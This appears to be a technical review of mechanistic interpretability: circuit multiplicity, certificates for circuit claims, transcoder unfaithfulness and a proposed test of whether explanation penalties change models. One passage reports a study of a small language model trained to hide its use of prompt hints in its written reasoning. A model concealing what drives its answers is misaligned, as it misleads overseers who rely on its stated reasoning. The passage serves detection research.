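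Méloux and colleagues also ask whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help people control it, and several explanations can do that equally well. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. I accept this argument for interventions on which the explanations agree. It doesn't help when $p = q = 0$, where they make different predictions, or when someone wants to remove a behaviour by deleting one circuit and needs to know whether another would still produce it.

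Results from networks with a handful of units may not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the two are very different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Those layers had at most three units each, so this is still weak evidence about large models.

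### Many circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for several circuits in GPT-2 that could each complete the Mary and John sentences. After finding one circuit, their search penalised any reuse of its connections. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, solved every example with all other connections switched off. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections used by either. Across 20 circuits, only 11 connections appeared in every one.

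The small overlap makes the circuits look more different than they are. Those 11 connections alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them gave it 86.7% of the time. Removing these three from the circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. The researchers found good circuits without the three only after splitting the sentences by the order of the names and searching separately for each order.

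Switching off about 96% of a network's connections also puts it in a state it wasn't trained in. A search that chooses from roughly 32,500 connections may put together a solution that the intact network doesn't use.

Circuits can also differ in their connections and still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used words of different frequency to extract, from five Pythia language models, 75 circuits that copy a repeated sequence. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests detected a difference.

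Other circuits are not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 86 pairs, the circuit for one variant worked on the other, but not vice versa. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise reports that circuits found under different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. Finding out whether two circuits represent one mechanism requires testing each on the other's cases, not just comparing their lists of connections.

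*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are fairly consistent within a task, but share most of their parts with circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but much less consistent within it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested for alternative circuits while leaving the rest of the network running. It used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer, Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their activations from the first step alone often changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

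This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly favored the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it favored it more strongly. The neurons' effects were also nearly additive. The separate subsets may therefore each have a small effect on an answer that was easy to change, and need not be separate mechanisms.

### Different circuits behind the same answers

The other requirement is that networks with different mechanisms should get different circuits even if they behave alike. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry their hidden activations from each step to the next. Each network had six hidden units and learned to report whether a sequence of six binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 answered correctly on all 64 possible sequences.

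To find which units carried the running count, the researchers used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the experimenter predicts the new output in advance. The network reads the first three digits of a base sequence and, separately, three digits from a donor sequence. The experimenter overwrites a set $S$ of hidden units in the base run with their values from the donor run, then lets the network read the rest of the base sequence. If $S$ carries the count, the network should answer as if the first three digits had the donor's count.

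Suppose the base starts with 100, the donor is 110, and the remaining digits are 010. The base sequence has two 1s, so the normal answer is "even". The donor's two 1s and the one in the remaining digits make three, so a successful swap changes the answer to "odd". Let $\mu_S$ be the success rate over all 512 combinations of this kind. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

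$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, ten networks had a circuit size of 2, nineteen had a size of 3, and one had a size of 4. Reordering the units wouldn't change these numbers.

However, circuit size describes a mechanism only crudely. All 30 networks might use the same algorithm but store the count in different numbers of units. A tiny change in success rate can also change the circuit size by a whole unit if it crosses the threshold. During one network's training, the success rate of the best three-unit set rose past 0.9, so the circuit size fell from 4 to 3, although the network's accuracy was 100% just before and just after.

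He and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary and John sentences with six versions of GPT-2 small, swapping the outputs of attention heads at the last word. One version was OpenAI's original, and the other five were trained the same way except for the random seed.

| Model | Accuracy | Best pair of heads, $\mu_S$ | Best three heads, $\mu_S$ | Size at $\tau = 0.9$ | Size at $\tau = 0.95$ |
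|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

The original differs substantially from the others, since its best pair redirects the answer less than half the time. The differences between the seeds are much smaller and affect the circuit size only at the higher threshold.

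The smallest circuit was unique here, unlike in the tiny XOR networks. In each of the five seeded models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed 0.9. But which circuit is smallest still depends on the experiment. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the smallest set consists of three heads in layers 7 and 8. The three connections that Chen and colleagues found for the same task run through one head in layer 10, which wasn't among the 14 heads whose swaps moved the answer most. Chen and colleagues looked for connections that could do the task with everything else switched off, while He and colleagues redirected an otherwise intact network.

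### What outputs can't settle

He and colleagues also work out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish. They define a certificate as a rule for when to assert a claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it under the rule must be at most a small $\alpha$, such as 5%.

Some claims about how a network computes can't be established from its outputs alone. For example, the networks $f$ and $g$ from the discussion of implementation invariance are equivalent, but only $f$ applies its threshold after combining the features. A test for this property that uses only outputs receives the same data from both networks. If it gives a false positive for $g$ at most 5% of the time, it also detects the property in $f$ at most 5% of the time, regardless of the number of trials. Measuring one internal value is enough to distinguish the networks, because at the input $(0, 0)$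 the value entering the last ReLU is −1 in $f$ and 0 in $g$.

The general measure is the information distance:

$$D^* = \max_{w}\,\inf_{\theta'}\,\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, and $\theta'$ runs over the mechanisms for which the claim is false. The experimenter spends a share $w_a$ of the trials on experiment $a$, and $P^a$ gives the probabilities of its outcomes. The KL term is the average evidence that one trial provides for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. The distance is therefore the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible. A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs at least

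$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. If the distance is zero, no such certificate exists.

In an example with noise, He and colleagues construct two networks, one with feedback loops and the other a chain without any, that have identical output probabilities at a chosen delay. Outputs at that delay provide no evidence about which network produced them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

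For circuit claims, the distance depends on how far the best set's success rate is above the threshold. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum is about 293 interventions if the best set succeeds 94% of the time, and about 5,230 if it succeeds 91% of the time. In practice, certifying a circuit size of at most 2 took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343.

### Claims registered in advance

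The researchers then tested seven other language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, on the name task, on recalling capital cities and on multiple-choice questions. Before each test they registered claims of the form "at most $k$ heads are enough at threshold $\tau$" and predictions of how many interventions a certificate would take. They tested 223 claims and certified 220, and 89% of the intervention counts fell within the predicted range.

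The high success rate isn't surprising, since a pilot study had already suggested that the registered claims were true. The predicted costs are more impressive. The certificates also guard against a common error. In the GPT-2 experiments, simply measuring success rates on 100 prompts led 38% of the time to asserting claims that were false by half a percentage point.

These claims avoid part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised. "Some set of at most three heads is enough" remains true if a hundred other sets are also enough, so one example can establish it. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more work, because every smaller set must be shown to fail. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

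When both kinds of certificate succeed, they determine the exact circuit size. Three models of the Qwen2.5 family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At $\tau = 0.9$, the circuit size was 2 in the model with 1.5 billion weights and 3 in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion. The certificates establish the smallest number of heads that can redirect the answer, but not the algorithm those heads carry out.

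### Comparing algorithms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They call a description of a network's algorithm an "interpretation" and any network that matches that description an "implementation" of it. Under their principle, two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

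To apply this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter to the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other, so a change of basis makes little difference. After $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, let $s$ be the number of times that a network's own variant was closer. The score, called congruity, is

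$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so $s \approx n$ and the score is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one of them after replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers with different weights and designs, all at least 96% accurate.

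Transformers that shared an algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the two that look for duplicates. The score therefore seems to reflect partial similarity as well as identity.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary and John sentences. Earlier circuit studies had concluded that models within each family solve the task the same way, but that the two families solve it differently. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier conclusion, although the families differ in their training data and design, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. The hand-built transformers are better evidence on this point because their designs varied within each algorithm.

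The principle offers a way to handle the multiplicity that Méloux and colleagues found. Comparing two individual circuits can be misleading if many circuits implement the same interpretation, so Sun and Toneva compare whole families of implementations. The resulting notion of sameness is stricter than requiring equal outputs but looser than requiring equal weights.

How strict an invariance requirement is depends on which changes to a network count as harmless. An interpretation that specifies only the function fits every network that computes it, while one that specifies every step may fit only a single circuit. For positive inputs, the description "subtract $x_2$ and a threshold from $x_1$" fits both $f$ and $g$, but a description that also specifies where the threshold acts cannot fit both.

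Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone doesn't provide an interpretation. But it can make one easier to find, because if a small Pythia model and a large one are equivalent on a task, interpreting the small one is enough.

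## Checking whether training changed the model or only its explanations

A training penalty can even out a network's attribution scores without changing how the network responds when an input is missing. Experimenters can detect this by measuring outputs, but only for the input changes they try. Comparing the internals of networks trained with and without the penalty could show how they differ and which other inputs to test. But some tools for studying internals replace parts of the network with a more readable imitation, which can produce the same outputs through a different computation.

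### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. A transcoder is a model trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It is wider than the MLP, but only a few of its units are active at a time. Researchers call these internal units features, but they are different from the input features in earlier sections.

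Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the feature activations at that layer, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU is a ReLU that outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active features.

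A replacement model uses the predictions in place of the MLPs. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but it used prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable.

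To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. The output matches the original exactly, but only because of this correction. They use this local replacement model to draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much each token or active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph satisfies a kind of completeness at every step.

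As with input attributions, scores that add up correctly can still be unfaithful, so the researchers also intervened on the original model. In the graph, one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they perturbed both models, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

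Attribution graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came just before it. If a training penalty changed a network's attention, comparing attribution graphs could miss the change.

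### Right outputs, wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example of a transcoder that computes the right answer differently from the original. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random lists learns these same units. Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responds specifically to $p$ and writes all of $p$ to the output:

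$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p \cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, the ReLU gives $3 - 2 = 1$ at $x = p$, so the output is correct. The transcoder uses one active feature for this list instead of three, which lowers its sparsity penalty. But the original doesn't treat $p$ specially. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original returns $(1.1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ and the memorised feature returns $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1, \ldots)$.

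Since the two mechanisms respond differently to small changes, Olah tried penalising the difference between their Jacobians, the tables of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. This removed the memorised feature, but some of the others remained slightly distorted. A weakness of this penalty, shared by penalties on attributions, is that it constrains derivatives only at the training points. Olah notes that a transcoder could satisfy it with features that have large weights but are barely active. He presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

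Later work on language models found a similar mismatch. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this similarity. With only the remaining features, it was about 0.05.

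They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in the random seed. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder. So if someone trained a new transcoder for each of two networks, many features would differ even if the networks were identical. Neurons don't have this problem because they don't need to be trained separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model keeping only the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, predicted the original's outputs better than transcoders did. However, they measured faithfulness to the MLP only through derivatives, not larger interventions.

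### Several steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders can also remove a step from a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, demonstrates this on a network built by hand. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four units:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

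The second layer combines them into $\mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected whole combinations of inputs and wrote the answer directly to the second layer. One feature that could do this is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, which is 1 for the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and 0 for the other fifteen.

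Intervening on $e$ distinguishes the two mechanisms. For that input, $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so the original outputs 1. Holding $e$ at 0 changes the original's output to 0. The replacement still outputs 1 because nothing in it uses $e$. A graph of the replacement would show the inputs acting directly on the answer, without the intermediate step.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. For each active feature, it is

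$$\tanh\big(c\,\|W_i\|\,a_i\big)$$

where $W_i$ joins together everything the feature writes to all layers, and $c$ is a constant. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of two layers gives $\|W_i\| = \sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, whereas two separate features would have lengths adding up to 2. The tanh levels off for large values, which makes the second write cheaper still. Adding to what an active feature writes therefore usually costs less than activating another feature later on.

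The evidence from language models is consistent with this but less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders, which can write to only one layer, had a similar number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the most likely output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but built up steadily through the network with single-layer transcoders.

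The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer transcoders found general features for lists of present-tense verbs, alongside features specific to the licence. The cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had memorised the text. Steering with the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which supports the single-layer explanation. But nobody knows the true circuit, so this case can't establish how often cross-layer transcoders give wrong explanations.

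Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated the problem. Their cross-layer transcoders shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3, mostly by merging repeated features. But in one example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, and the shorter graph didn't show this.

### Stable circuits and specific circuits

Using the network's own parts avoids the errors of a replacement, but the choice of parts matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits of single neurons, on six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half the examples.

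They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that was also in the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy on a task fell when they removed that task's circuit with how much it fell, on average, when they removed another task's circuit. They used two scoring methods, RelP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG estimates the effects of patching by averaging gradients between two prompts.

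| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks: EAP-IG, RelP | Single neurons: EAP-IG, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

When the circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing the circuit for an unrelated task did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. There were exceptions both for neuron circuits and for circuits of heads and blocks. Removing the neuron circuit for the Mary and John sentences did not reduce accuracy on them, and the heads and blocks found only in the addition circuit were specific to addition.

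The scoring method affected which heads and blocks were in a circuit more than the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared 23% of the heads and blocks that appeared in either one, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A comparison of circuits before and after training should therefore use the same method both times. Circuits of heads and blocks might not show a change in how a network does one task, and circuits of neurons might differ only because the examples were different.

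### A model trained to hide its use of hints

In *Believe it or Not*, a 2026 workshop study, Singhal and Kumar looked for the internal effects of training that had made a small language model's stated reasoning unfaithful. The model answered multiple-choice questions with 98% accuracy when the prompt contained a hint and 38% without one, but its written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

They examined the altered model using cross-layer transcoders trained on the original. Where the transcoders predicted the altered model's activations poorly, the researchers inferred that training had added new computation. The errors were concentrated in the later layers, and two transcoder features that were inactive in the original model were active on every prompt tested.

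This showed that training had changed something inside the model, but not that the change was about hiding the hint. Training had also altered the format of the answers, and the hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth of the total change. The pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints whatever they contain. I don't think it proves this, because a large change in format common to both conditions could also produce a high correlation.

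A model trained in the same way, but without learning to hide anything, would be a better comparison. Differences between it and the altered model would be more likely to concern the hints.

### The nearest existing comparisons

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare a network's circuits before and after explanation regularization, although two come close.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a language model to predict whether removing a cue, such as a suggested answer, would change its response. The training examples described the model's behaviour before training. An additional term in the training objective discouraged that behaviour from changing, but it still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for suggested answers,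 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

The researchers then patched activations at many positions in the prompt and measured the effects on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions, compared with 0.527 for a model trained without the additional term. Guo and colleagues conclude that the answer and the explanation use the same activations. The result is consistent with this, but a single position can hold several kinds of information, so the two could also depend on different information at the same position. The study also compares two ways of training and doesn't track how the circuit for the answer changed.

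Fel and colleagues trained a bird classifier with a penalty on its reliance on the background, which they measured inside the network. In the training pictures, the background always matched the type of bird, so training on the labels alone didn't favour using the bird over the background. After training with the penalty, accuracy reached its ceiling even on the hardest combinations of bird and background. This is the kind of change in behaviour that separates model B from model C. Information about the background could often still be read from the activations, so finding information inside a network doesn't show that its output depends on that information. In some cases, training also moved the information to where the original detector no longer found it, though a newly fitted one did.

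### A proposed before-and-after test

What follows is a proposal, based on the results above, for finding out whether a training constraint changed a model or only its explanations.

The first step is to train two groups of networks, one with the explanation penalty and one without, using the same design, data and training time, and perhaps ten random seeds for each group. A single pair isn't enough, because retraining alone can change the results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice its benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. A third group could have an equally strong penalty on an arbitrary target, to show what any such penalty does.

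The experimenter then chooses a set of interventions in advance and applies the same ones to every network. This avoids the problem in the brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues, which removed the pixels that each network's own heatmap ranked highest. The interventions should include both small changes and large ones, such as a broken thermometer or a different background.

For every network, the experimenter compares the measured effects with those the attributions imply. Some of the attributions should come from methods that weren't used in training. Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers on gradient-based explanations and found that gains in plausibility carried over more reliably to other gradient-based methods than to methods that perturb the input. The objectives that improved behaviour most didn't necessarily improve plausibility most.

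For the thermometers, the quantity to compare is how unequally the network treats the two instruments. One should calculate the difference for each network first and average afterwards, since networks that each read only one thermometer could still have equal scores on average. At $t = 1$, using integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the three models would give these results:

| Model | Difference between scores | Difference between costs of losing each thermometer | Error in each predicted cost |
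|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | ½ |

If the penalised networks resemble B, training has really changed how they respond to losing a thermometer, whereas if they resemble C, it has only made their explanations consistent. The conclusion should specify which interventions it covers, because C's response to very small errors in a reading has really changed. Results should also be reported for each run, because the average cost difference across a mixture of networks like B and C would fit neither.

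Failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none. Before the experiment, one should decide the largest change in the costs that would count as negligible, say 0.1. If the cost difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, ten runs per group give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05 for the difference between the groups' averages, which is narrow enough to show that a change is negligible. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval is about ±0.28, so a result near zero would be inconclusive.

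### Comparing the circuits

Comparing circuits requires its own estimate of noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly searched the same GPT-2 model for a circuit, with different search settings. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimated a different source of noise by resampling the test prompts for a fixed circuit. Its median threshold for a meaningful difference in performance was 5.6 percentage points.

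Differences between circuits from penalised and unpenalised networks are evidence that the penalty mattered only if they are larger than the differences between circuits from two unpenalised networks with different seeds. The order of hidden units and attention heads is arbitrary, so comparing their positions across separately trained networks means little. It is safer to compare measures that don't depend on order, such as the smallest number of heads that can redirect an answer.

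If the penalty is added during further training of an existing model, the units largely keep their places, so the connections can be compared directly. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made such a comparison for another kind of further training. It compared the model before and after on its 1,000 highest-scoring connections, the importance of each component, and the depth at which the attribution was concentrated. Where the connections differ, each circuit still needs to be tested on the other circuit's cases, as with the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

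The thermometer models show why the inputs for this comparison matter. With $d = x_1 - x_2$, one can build B and C as model A plus a correction:

$$B = x_1 - \frac d2, \qquad C = x_1 - \frac d2\,w(d)$$

On every training record $d = 0$, so both corrections are zero. Patching between ordinary records would therefore reveal only the path from $x_1$ in all three models, so the experimenter has to include records where the thermometers disagree. At $(0, 1)$, the correction adds ½ to B's output and nothing to C's. Overwriting the correction with its value from $(1, 1)$, which is zero, lowers B's output from ½ to 0 and leaves C's at 0.

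Another network could compute the same function as B by averaging the readings directly, without a correction. This difference in circuits wouldn't affect whether the penalty had changed the model's response to a dead thermometer. The effects on outputs should settle that question, and the circuits can help explain the answer and suggest further tests. For example, recording C's correction as the readings move apart would show that it vanishes at a difference of about 0.1, so the experimenter would know to test on both sides of that point.

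### Trying the test on a known answer

Before trusting the procedure on trained networks, one should run it on networks with weights set by hand, like the one Zhang and colleagues built. It should return "real change" for a hand-built A and B, and for a hand-built A and C it should label the loss of a thermometer "cosmetic".

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (2026) describes two sources of larger test cases: Tracr, which compiles programs into transformers, and InterpBench, a set of partly artificial transformers with specified circuits. The paper uses known circuits to test whether a standard score can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. This test is a useful check on whatever score the comparison uses.

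Failing to find a new circuit in the penalised networks would be weak evidence that training hadn't created one, because circuit search methods can miss connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three such methods on InterpBench, and 72–81% of their errors were missed connections.

| Verdict | Attribution scores | Effects of the chosen interventions | Known test cases |
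|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | Move by more than the variation between seeds | Move by a matching amount | Correctly classified |
| Cosmetic consistency | Move by more than the variation between seeds | Stay within the margin set in advance | Correctly classified |
| No verdict | Any other result | Too uncertain, or don't match the scores | Or misclassified |

A test that finds a "real change" can still overstate it if the test uses only a few interventions. For example, a test that used only dead thermometers would classify model D with B and miss D's uneven response to smaller faults.
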